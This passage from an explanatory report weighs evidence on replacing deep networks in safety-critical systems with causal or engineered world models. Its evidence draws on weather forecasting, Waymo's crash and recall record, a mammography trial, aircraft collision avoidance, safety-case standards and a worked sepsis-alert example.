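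The network still depends on physics-based models. ECMWF trained it mainly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines historical observations with a physics-based model. Each new forecast also starts from an analysis that ECMWF produces with its physics model. *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Allen, Markou and colleagues, 2025) presents Aardvark, a network that forecasts directly from observations and so doesn't need that analysis, though its training still used ERA5.

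### How ECMWF introduced its learned system

ECMWF began publishing experimental AIFS forecasts in 2023. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) report in *AIFS – ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system* that the centre ran the network four times a day alongside its physics model. They scored both systems against later analyses and against measurements from weather stations and balloons. The measurements matter because an analysis comes partly from the physics model and could share its errors.

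The network became operational in February 2025, after more than a year of public forecasts. *ECMWF's AI forecasts become operational* (2025) reports that the network beat physics-based models by up to 20 per cent on many measures and used about a thousandth of the energy they need to make a forecast.

Early learned models had a weakness that came from their training. Suppose a storm is equally likely to bring winds of 60 kilometres an hour to a town or to miss it and leave the air still. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 30, a wind that will not occur. A set of forecasts, known as an ensemble, can represent both possibilities. To train a network to produce one, developers can use the continuous ranked probability score,

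E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where y is what happens, X and X′ are random members of the ensemble, and lower scores are better. An ensemble in which half the members predict 60 and half predict 0 scores 30 − 15 = 15 whichever outcome occurs, while an ensemble that always predicts 30 scores 30.

ECMWF used a score of this type to train an ensemble version of AIFS, which became operational in July 2025. It kept running the physics-based ensemble as well, because it still needed that system for detail finer than the network's grid spacing of about 31 kilometres and for processes such as the interaction between the atmosphere and the ocean. Many users, however, could replace one forecast with the other.

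### Hurricanes and record-breaking weather

Google DeepMind's hurricane model provides some of the strongest recent evidence for learned forecasts. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center, which has used AI models since June 2025, ranks the model among its best tools. The extra day could give a city more time to evacuate.

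The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared the model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths more accurately, by up to 30 per cent at five days, and their strength about as well. The comparison covers only part of one season, and therefore few storms. The forecasters also consult many models, including this one, so the comparison does not directly test a neural network against a physics-based model.

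*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compared ECMWF's physics model with several versions of three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on weather beyond anything in their training data. Here, the physics model did better, with smaller errors for record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast lengths. The learned models predicted too few records, and their forecasts of record heat were too cool, especially when the new record far exceeded the old one. These models date from 2022 and 2023, and the study did not include AIFS or DeepMind's hurricane model, so newer systems may do better.

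An experiment by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, helps explain the pattern. They trained copies of a network called FourCastNet on different selections of past weather. A copy trained without any tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5 forecast ordinary weather as well as the others but could not accurately forecast category 5 storms. Copies whose training data lacked such storms in only one ocean basin could forecast them there with some skill, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

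The hurricane results are compatible with the failures on records because DeepMind trained its model on nearly 5,000 past cyclones. A typical dangerous hurricane resembles something in that data, while a record exceeds everything previously seen at that place. Physics-based models also contain approximations tuned to past weather, but their basic equations still apply in record heat. A warning service that switched to a neural network because of its average score could lose accuracy in record-breaking weather, when warnings matter most.

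### Why the weather could settle the comparison

ECMWF could test its network without putting anyone at risk because a forecast doesn't affect the weather. Whichever model the public relies on, ECMWF can score both against the same daily observations. A hospital can score two sepsis predictors this way only until their alerts begin to influence treatment.

Insulin controllers cannot be scored this way. The Virginia researchers ran both algorithms in the background and learned how far their doses differed, but they could observe only how the delivered dose affected a patient's glucose. To learn which controller is better, researchers have to let each one control the pump, so the direct comparisons are short and involve few people. A car's planner cannot be scored this way either, although engineers can score the part that predicts where other vehicles will go.

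A causal or world model that predicts without acting could be adopted the way AIFS was. Its developers would publish its predictions alongside the deep network's for a year or more before anyone relied on them, then introduce it in stages while the old system kept running. They would also have to report scores for the rarest and most harmful events separately. Zhang and colleagues found the physics model's advantage on record-breaking weather only by scoring those events on their own, because it does not show in an average over ordinary days.

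## Deployment records

A driverless taxi's planner, by contrast, has to control the car before anyone can learn how safe the planner is. Alphabet's Waymo has operated driverless taxis on a large scale, and its fleet has one of the best-documented safety records of any system that relies on deep networks.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes on ordinary streets with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The approximate counts below follow from the crash reductions it publishes.

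| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or a death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The largest reduction was at junctions, where the cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles against an expected 404. The smallest was in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against an expected 169. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison. A fleet would have to drive roughly Waymo's total mileage without a single death to show that it was no deadlier than the average American driver.

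The human benchmark matters as much as the crash count. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo built theirs from police records and official mileage estimates, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways to match the fleet's own driving. They then raised the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Finally, they gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The resulting benchmark is 6.71 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would have been a poor standard for either city.

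The correction for unreported crashes is an estimate, and it favours Waymo. Without it, the overall benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would then be 74 per cent below the benchmark instead of 82 per cent.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by insurers, have independently compared driverless cars with human drivers. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' descriptions of their automated vehicles' crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22 per cent met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less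 often than people* (2026).

The results varied more by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes. The two studies counted different kinds of crash over different periods, and Waymo also adjusted for where in the city its cars drove. It is fairly well established that driverless cars crash less often than human drivers on these streets, but the size of the estimated reduction depends on choices like these.

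### Objections to the comparison

Driverless taxis often travel with nobody inside who could be injured. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined the more serious crashes involving any company's driverless cars from 2021 to 2024. Someone was hurt in 28.1 per cent of them, compared with 65.6 per cent of similarly serious crashes involving human drivers. When the driverless car had passengers, the share was 43.8 per cent. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in severity.

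Those figures allow a rough check of Waymo's claim. If its empty cars had been as likely as its occupied ones to be in a crash that hurt someone, its injury rate would rise by about 56 per cent and its advantage would shrink from 82 to 72 per cent. Also removing the correction for unreported crashes would leave an advantage of 59 per cent. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82 per cent. Empty cars inflate the result but are unlikely to explain most of it.

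The lack of freeway data is harder to correct for. Freeways account for 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Waymo, now being tested in Philly, has a safer track record* (2026). Waymo excluded freeways from the benchmark too, so the comparison is fair for city streets but doesn't apply to freeways.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raises a different objection in an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles were driven by versions it no longer uses. Waymo acknowledges this, but says it pools the miles because dividing the record would leave too few crashes in each part, and that recent miles make up most of the total. The pooled record is good evidence that a company can produce safe versions, but weaker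 evidence that its current version is safe. Reimer also thinks a company that wants to expand its fleet has to make it "magnitudes safer" than human drivers, not just safer.

Waymo can suspend its service in a storm, while many people keep driving. The benchmark uses official mileage figures, which are annual averages, so it cannot exclude the hours when Waymo's cars were parked. It also does not adjust for time of day, which could put Waymo at a disadvantage because crash rates are higher late at night.

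### Stoppages, closed lanes and recalls

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as an all-way stop, but it sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm what to do. Waymo (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also sent so many requests at once that staff fell behind. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. A commentary from Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis blocked others, which is difficult to resolve if remote staff deal with each car separately. Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and later gave the cars more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive.

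A stationary car that nobody hits adds nothing to an injury count, even if it delays an ambulance. The episode also shows that one unusual event can stop hundreds of cars together, a risk that average crash rates don't capture. This can happen because a whole fleet runs similar software and depends on the same staff, whereas human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time.

Waymo had a more persistent problem on freeways. It began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. SFist (2026) reported that in May 2026 Waymo withdrew from freeways in four metropolitan areas because of trouble with construction zones, a day after it suspended all service in Atlanta and three Texas cities over flooding. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past ramp-closure signs. The recall that followed 13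 such incidents was the fleet's sixth, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*.

Waymo made changes and gradually returned to freeways from late July. Between 1 October and 6 November its cars were in eight more closed-lane incidents, and three more followed on 9 November. In a separate case, a car used the shoulder to try to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", and Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the resulting recall covered all 4,488 vehicles and had no final remedy. Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways for now.

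The second recall concerned junctions where people direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal and something then briefly hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had already finished updating the fleet. Federal regulators are examining whether an earlier update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, because most recorded violations came after it. Two agencies are investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

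Waymo says the closed-lane incidents involved no injuries or collisions. The incidents do not contradict the 82 per cent figure, which covers only ordinary streets, but they show that it predicts little about a new setting. They are also an example of repairs that did not last. To calculate how often the cars enter closed lanes, people outside the company would need to know how many work zones the cars passed correctly.

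### Why the record does not isolate deep learning

Neither the crash figures nor the recalls can safely be attributed to deep networks alone, because a Waymo car is a hybrid system. Deep networks interpret the sensors, predict what other road users will do and help choose a path. Waymo also uses detailed maps, staff who can respond when the car requests guidance, and restrictions on where and when it drives. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that a car needs several types of sensor, not just cameras. In December 2025 the company also described a separate layer in the car that checks the paths its networks generate.

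Each of these parts could account for some of the good record. Laser sensors measure distance directly, which removes some errors a camera network might make. The service area also matters. Until November 2025, California's permit limited the service in Northern California to the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. To find out how much the networks contribute, Waymo would have to change one part at a time and compare fleets on the same roads.

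Identifying which component caused a failure is just as hard. A car might enter a closed lane because a network missed the cones, because the map was out of date, or because the planner wrongly treated the lane as usable. An engineered planner would help only in the last case.

The deployment record bears on one argument for replacement, Carchidi's claim that an error-prone part endangers everything connected to it and that isolating the part makes it useless. Waymo's cars use deep networks that certainly make errors, yet on city streets they have fewer injury crashes than human drivers and provide more than half a million rides a week. This counts against the claim that deep networks cannot be part of an acceptably safe car. It does not show whether a car with more engineered parts would be safer still, because no such car has driven comparable distances without a driver.

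Waymo also uses a learned world model, but mainly to test and train its driving software. In February 2026 it introduced the Waymo World Model, which builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive scenes. The Waymo model produces matching camera and laser data for situations the fleet has rarely or never met, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Engineers can change what the car did in a recorded drive and generate what might have followed.

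This use supports deep networks instead of replacing them, because it is meant to improve the driving networks before they encounter the same danger on a road. A simulator that draws the cones correctly but moves the construction workers in unlikely ways could give false reassurance. The incidents of autumn 2026 happened months after Waymo introduced the model.

### AI in medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of medical devices that use AI. It had passed 1,200 entries by mid-2025, about three-quarters of them in radiology. The list shows that manufacturers can get such devices authorized, but the number of entries is a poor measure of safety, because most of the devices reached the market by a route that requires the maker to show substantial equivalence to an existing device, often without a new clinical trial. The list also does not classify devices by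 type of model, so nobody can use it to compare deep networks with causal models.

Recalls show some of what goes wrong. In 2025 Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6 per cent, had been involved in 182 recalls. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common problems were errors in diagnosis or measurement. Most of the recalled devices had entered the market without published clinical validation.

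That finding supports more testing before sale. It is less informative about deep learning, because a recall can concern any part of a device, including ordinary software or a faulty display. Recall rates also don't measure harm. A widely used scanner with an alert manufacturer may be recalled several times, while a dangerous product that few people use may never be recalled.

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, provides much better evidence. Kristina Lång of Lund University and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, a deep-learning system scored the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of these examinations, and two read those with the highest scores.

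| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AI support also reduced the number of readings by radiologists by 44 per cent. The third row shows the trial's main outcome, the rate of cancers that appear between screenings. These include some that the readers missed, and they tend to be more dangerous. The investigators had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 per cent. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower with AI support, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. This met the standard for non-inferiority but did not establish that AI support reduces such cancers.

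Finding more cancers does not always benefit patients, because some would never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure deaths. It also used one AI product and one make of mammography machine in one region of Sweden, so a hospital with other equipment has reason to check for shortcuts like those the pneumonia network relied on. Even so, the trial is a strong reason to keep a deep network in this task, because it randomly assigned patients and compared complete screening procedures, with radiologists still making the decisions. Anyone who wanted to replace the network would have to test another kind of model in a similar trial, and no causal or world model has been tested in one.

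### An engineered model for avoiding collisions

Alternatives to deep learning have a long record in aviation. Since the early 1990s, large airliners have carried TCAS, a system that warns pilots of other aircraft and issues instructions to climb or descend. TCAS is a simple engineered world model that projects the paths of both aircraft and applies hand-written rules to the time remaining before they meet.

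ACAS X is a family of successors, which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory began to develop for the US Federal Aviation Administration in 2008. Its designers replaced most of the hand-written rules with a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and a list of costs. A computer then works out the best advice for every situation in the model. If s is the positions and speeds of the two aircraft and a is the advice, the expected cost is

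J(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min J(s′, a′).

Here c is the immediate cost, P is the probability that the next situation will be s′, and the last term is the cost of continuing with the best advice a′ from there. The computer works backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest and stores the results in a table. In flight, the system looks up the advice with the lowest cost, allowing for uncertainty in its sensors.

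In an invented example, a collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert a penalty of 0.01, and the system chooses the option with the lower expected penalty. If the chance of a collision is 0.5 per cent without an alert and 0.1 per cent with one, the expected penalty is 0.005 for silence and 0.011 for an alert, so the system stays silent. If the chances are 3 per cent and 0.2 per cent, the expected penalties are 0.03 and 0.012, so it tells the pilot to act. A lower penalty for alerts would produce earlier warnings and more false alarms. People choose that penalty, and other experts can inspect and dispute it.

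The system's explicit model also made errors easier to find, though it did not prevent them. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues formally proved the conditions under which an aircraft following given advice would stay safe. They compared these conditions with the tables from a version of ACAS X and found some situations where the advice conflicted with them. The developers had also tested the system in very large numbers of simulated encounters based on radar recordings.

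Standards bodies published specifications for the airliner version in 2018, and versions for drones followed. Most airliners still use TCAS, so ACAS X has far less experience in service. Its development shows that an optimised world model can get through aviation's standards process when the state consists of a few measurable quantities and physics describes the motion well. But neither system replaced a deep network. Engineers considered the opposite change for ACAS Xu, a drone version, and trained neural networks that could replace its table.

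### Where other alternatives are in service

Engineered world models also set doses in many insulin pumps and have produced weather forecasts for decades. There are almost no public records of the other alternatives being deployed. No high-stakes service is publicly known to use a causal model, or a learned world model that plans its actions, to make its main decisions.

Causal methods inform important decisions made by people. In 2021, for example, the FDA approved tacrolimus for lung-transplant patients using evidence from a transplant registry, without a new randomised trial. Officials reviewed that analysis once and had time to question its assumptions. A system that repeatedly used a causal model to choose patients' treatments would need evidence that its recommendations remained sound without such a review.

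Driving is the high-stakes field where learned world models have come closest to deployment. Comma.ai trained a driving network inside a learned world model and released the network in openpilot, its driver-assistance software. The world model itself does not run in the car, and a human driver must supervise the network that does. Waymo's driving software includes a World Decoder, which predicts other road users' behaviour and generates possible paths for the car. By a broad definition, then, a learned world model may already help drive a robotaxi, but as part of the deep-learning system it is supposed to replace. AMI Labs lists healthcare and industrial control among its intended uses, but these plans are not evidence of safety.

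Because of this absence, nobody can support a switch to the alternatives by pointing to years of safe operation, as supporters of engineered controllers can for insulin pumps. The absence is not evidence that the alternatives are dangerous, since developers may not have tried them or may have judged that a combination works better.

### Biases in the records

All of these records are biased towards conditions in which the system already works. Waymo chooses its cities, regulators set limits, and both withdraw the cars from roads where they do badly, so the crash record grows fastest in favourable places. Insulin pump records have the same bias if doctors prescribe pumps mainly to patients who can manage them. A fair comparison needs two systems that are permitted to operate in the same area, or at least a record of how often each one declined to operate.

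A deployment record can be useless for comparison if it counts failures but not how much the system was used. American companies must report their automated vehicles' crashes but not the miles those vehicles drive. The IIHS researchers found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise's vehicles, 10 involving Zoox's and 10 involving other companies', but could not calculate a crash rate for any of them. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) separates these reports, which help regulators notice events, from studies that also measure exposure, such as miles driven. Those studies give stronger evidence, but they still depend on a benchmark that matches the roads and conditions.

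Companies also supply most of the raw data. Waymo publishes its data so that others can repeat the analysis, which is a safeguard, but even the independent IIHS study relied on mileage that Waymo supplied. The companies' crash descriptions can also mislead. Jang used a language model to identify from these descriptions which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes where the recorded damage showed that the automated vehicle struck the other, the language model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7. Jang therefore used the recorded points of contact for the main result, which was that in serious rear-end crashes automated vehicles hit another vehicle about once for every eight times they were hit.

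Towing records similarly distort the federal data. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle was towed, and in 159 the other vehicle was. Operators often have a car towed because it can no longer drive itself, even when the damage is slight, so treating every tow as a sign of a serious crash would make the automated fleet look worse than it is.

An established system's largest advantage is the exposure it has already accumulated. Suppose a developer built a taxi around an engineered planner and wanted to show that it had half of Waymo's present rate of injury crashes. The formula for comparing two systems would require about 70 million miles from each in the same conditions. Waymo has driven almost four times that distance, while the new taxi would start from zero. If the new taxi's crash rate were only 20 per cent lower than Waymo's, each would need more than 500 million miles, which is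 farther than Waymo has driven.

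## What a safety case for the switch would contain

A new system that lacks an established one's operating record needs other evidence to be approved for use. Developers often present that evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They break the main claim into smaller ones, attach evidence to each, and record the assumptions behind them. An assessor then looks for anything that would defeat a claim, such as an overlooked hazard or a test that did not resemble real use.

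### Tracing requirements to code

For conventional software, regulators rely heavily on evidence about how engineers built it. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airliner software, engineers first work out what could happen if a program failed. The more severe the outcome, the more checking the program needs. They write requirements, link each one to the code that carries it out, and link both to tests. These links help engineers find missing functions and code that no requirement calls for, which may do something nobody intended.

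Suppose a warning must sound when an aircraft is below 500 feet and its wheels are up. For the most critical software, testers must show that each condition can change the result by itself. This takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the altitude condition true, and one with only the wheel condition true. If a programmer typed "or" instead of "and", the warning would wrongly sound in the last two tests.

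Aviation's failure-rate target is too strict to demonstrate by testing, so authorities accept thorough evidence about a program's development under DO-178C, which assigns no failure rate to the finished program. The evidence shows the code meets its requirements, but the requirements may be wrong. An engineered world model could go through the same process, and an assessor could trace its stopping-distance formula to a single line of code.

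### What changes when a component learns

The code that runs a deep network is mostly a short loop of multiplications and additions. Processing a single image may execute every line, so tracing requirements to code shows almost nothing about whether the network recognises pedestrians. That depends on the weights, and nobody writes requirements for individual weights.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study of systems such as automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid, points out that a set of training examples takes the place of the written specification. Engineers therefore have to specify the data, including how much they need and how it must vary. For example, six kinds of light, five kinds of weather, four types of road and ten postures make 1,200 combinations, or 120,000 images at 100 for each. Adding five degrees of concealment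 raises the total to 600,000. Engineers may also forget a source of variation. The study warns that methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs assume that the training data varies in every important way, which engineers cannot check before deployment.

The committee contrasts the 97 per cent accuracy of a leading image classifier with a common safety requirement of one error in a billion, and concludes that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap. The comparison is rough because the 97 per cent comes from a 2019 network and counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. A car also sees the same pedestrian in many successive images, so an error on one image is not a failure of the car.

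Carchidi cites the study to argue for investment beyond deep learning, but the committee itself recommends designing systems that can meet the target even though their learned components cannot. Engineers might add radar, fault detection or a network that flags its low-confidence outputs. Six independent checks that each missed 3 per cent of hazards would together miss fewer than one hazard in a billion, but real checks are seldom independent.

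The committee also wants learned components themselves to improve, with verified accuracy across all the conditions in which they operate. One of the ten gaps in its research agenda is the lack of practical ways to prevent, or at least detect, the learning of non-causal relationships. That supports research on causal methods, but the committee does not propose giving up machine learning. Its concerns about data also apply to learned world models and to causal models whose numbers come from records. Even if doctors can justify every arrow in such a causal model, the records may not represent their patients.

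### What current rules require

For cars, the International Organization for Standardization's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) describes how to argue that AI in a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The specification is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. It concentrates on machine learning but does not go into the details of particular methods, such as deep networks. It includes chapters on choosing an AI technology, building the safety argument and re-evaluating that argument during operation, with a section on re-approval after retraining.

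ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026 and has since registered projects for a full standard in several parts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements for any AI technology, and later parts will add detail for specific methods. A companion report, DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026), is still being prepared, so manufacturers do not yet have a settled set of measures.

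The more safety depends on an AI system, the more evidence the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires from its developer. EASA (2026) expects evidence that includes representative data, tests of robustness, explanations suited to the use, a realistic role for people, and monitoring in service. It adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. In June 2026 it released draft guidance that extends its earlier work to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI (EASA, 2026).

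In the United States, the maker of an authorised medical device usually has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the maker can instead ask the FDA to authorise a plan for future changes. According to the FDA's 2024 guidance, the plan should contain a list of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Retraining a network on data from new hospitals could fit such a plan, but replacing it with a causal model would probably require a new application.

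These bodies ask developers for evidence that a particular system is safe for a particular use, and none of them prefers deep networks, causal models or world models. Some systems can meet these demands more easily than others. A readable causal model is easier to explain, though its developers also have to justify the causal links it assumes. Assessors can evaluate an engineered model written as ordinary code with procedures they have applied for decades.

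### Guarding a component or trusting it

*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes two views of how to justify using a learned component. On the dependability view, the people who build and assess a critical system must understand almost completely how it works, what hazards it creates and how the design deals with them. Nobody understands a large network this well, so engineers should distrust it and assure the system around it. On the trustworthiness view, careful training, analysis, testing and restrictions can together justify some confidence in the network itself. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both views but write mainly from the first.

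Under EASA's proposed treatment of AI tools, a tool may need no approval of its own if people or other software fully and independently check its output. If a safety-related activity relies on unchecked output, the developer has to show that the tool is reliable enough for the risk.

The dependability view leads to runtime guards, which can be crude. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a car whose driving network identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. A simple emergency brake detects only an obstruction and stops the car hard, perhaps causing a rear-end collision. They suggest adding a second learned system, different from the first, which would treat the object as a possible hazard and change lanes early. The brake would still provide the safety guarantee, so the second system would only have to reduce how often the car needs the brake.

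Suppose the driving network causes an emergency once in 1,000 hours, and the brake fails in one emergency out of 10,000. The car then fails once in 10 million hours. If the middle layer resolves nine emergencies out of ten, the car fails once in 100 million hours, provided the remaining emergencies are no harder for the brake. They may well be harder, because the middle layer will have dealt with the easy ones.

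A more sophisticated guard checks planned actions against the car's model of the road, but a learned perception system builds that model from camera and laser data. Bloomfield and Rushby's long-term proposal is to reverse this process, so that the car uses its model of the road to predict what its sensors should detect, then corrects the model when the prediction is wrong. A large error, such as one caused by an obstacle that appears without warning, would trigger slower and more careful reasoning. This would give world models a role in perception as well as planning, but the paper includes no experiments to show that it works.

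The task partly determines which view is practical. No simple guard can catch a missed case of sepsis, so a hospital needs direct evidence about the component that raises the alarm.

### Using causal models to organise a safety case

Causal models can also help engineers assure a system's safety without replacing its neural networks. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes a causal model of the conditions in which a system can operate safely, covering its surroundings, its context and its own state. The model combines cause-and-effect links with probabilities and written rules, in a form that software can check. Engineers would use it to trace hazards to their causes, derive safety requirements and monitor the system in use.

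An invented example shows why the arrows matter. Rain shortens the distance at which a car's camera can detect an obstacle and also weakens braking. Suppose rain cuts the detection distance to 40 metres, and full braking slows the car by 8 metres per second every second on a dry road but only 5 on a wet one. If engineers account for the shorter detection distance but not the weaker braking, they will set a speed limit of 91 km/h. At that speed on the wet road, the car would hit a stationary obstacle at about 56 km/h. A diagram with arrows from rain to both detection and braking would show that both need adjusting, and the limit would fall to 72 km/h.

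Zou and colleagues use examples from autonomous driving to show how their method can connect hazards to safety requirements. Showing that the method makes cars safer would take a comparison, for instance of how many real hazards teams miss when they analyse the same car with and without the causal model. Software that checks the model's consistency could also still approve a speed that is unsafe in rain if nobody had included the effect of rain on braking.

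Zou writes elsewhere that the perception system, planner, simulator, runtime monitor and safety case may each use a different definition of the conditions in which a car can operate. If the simulator's "heavy rain" is lighter than the monitor's, the simulated tests won't cover some of the weather in which the monitor lets the car drive. A shared causal model could also make such a mismatch visible.

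The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, where Zou works, has also published a template called the BIG argument. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* describes how the template combines arguments about a learned component, the complete system and its ethical effects into one safety case. A developer could use such a template for a deep network or its replacement.

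### A staged replacement in a hospital

A hypothetical hospital treats 2,000 patients with sepsis a year, of whom 240 die. It uses a deep network to warn staff of possible cases and proposes to replace the network with a causal model. Doctors drew the arrows in the model's causal diagram to separate the effects of infection, such as fever, from the staff's response, such as antibiotic orders. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

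| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model warns staff before they suspect sepsis | Tests that count only early alerts | Its advantage disappears when late alerts are excluded |
| Its arrows are correct | Review by independent doctors, comparison with treatment trials | A supposed sign of infection turns out to be an effect of treatment |
| It works elsewhere and after changes | Records from hospitals chosen in advance | It misses more cases than the network at the worst hospital |
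| Patients do no worse | A randomised comparison | The trial cannot rule out an unacceptable rise in deaths |
| Staff can detect a decline and switch back | Monitoring and a rehearsed return to the network | The rehearsal fails, or nobody maintains the network |

The first test uses old records from six other hospitals, including one that has changed its records system. The evaluators set each model to raise the same number of alerts and count only those that come before a clinician suspects sepsis. They also test a third candidate, the existing network retrained without antibiotic orders, because that simpler fix might make the switch unnecessary.

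| Sepsis cases caught early | Average of six hospitals | Worst hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Network in use | 55% | 38% |
| Network retrained without antibiotic orders | 58% | 47% |
| Causal model | 58% | 51% |

The causal model clearly outperforms the network in use, but a retrained network matches it on average and achieves most of its gain at the worst hospital. After a short check, the hospital installs the retrained network, which becomes the new baseline for comparison. The causal model's remaining advantage is 4 percentage points at one hospital. If that hospital had only 300 sepsis cases, chance could explain the difference.

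Next, the causal model runs silently beside the retrained network for six months, during which 1,000 patients develop sepsis. Both models catch 500 of these cases early, the causal model alone catches 120, the network alone catches 90, and neither catches the other 290. The causal model is ahead by 3 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.2 to 5.8. The interval is this narrow because both models scored the same patients. If each model had scored a separate group of 1,000, the interval would run from about 1 point behind to 7 points ahead.

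The silent comparison slightly favours the network because staff see its alerts and order tests, which makes them more likely to diagnose sepsis in the patients it flags. If only the causal model flags a patient, the case may go unrecorded. Reviewers who do not know which model raised an alert should therefore examine a random sample of records, including some that neither model flagged. The silent run can also reveal practical faults that do not show up in old records, such as laboratory results that reach the model two hours late.

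Catching more cases does not prove that patients benefit, so the hospital joins 19 others of the same size in a trial that randomly assigns one of the two models to each ward. The investigators accept an increase in the death rate of up to 1 percentage point. That margin would allow 20 more deaths a year at the first hospital, so they have to explain which advantage of the causal model justifies it. A trial with 80 per cent power needs about 33,000 patients, which one hospital would take more than 16 years to enrol. Because patients on the same ward share staff and routines, this trial needs about half as many patients again, and the 20 hospitals can enrol them all in around 15 months.

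The investigators must also keep the alerts from affecting which patients they count. If a model's alerts lead doctors to diagnose 200 more mild cases a year, and all of those patients survive, the recorded death rate falls from 12 per cent to 10.9 per cent even though no additional patients have been saved. The trial therefore selects patients by signs recorded on arrival, before either model can raise an alert.

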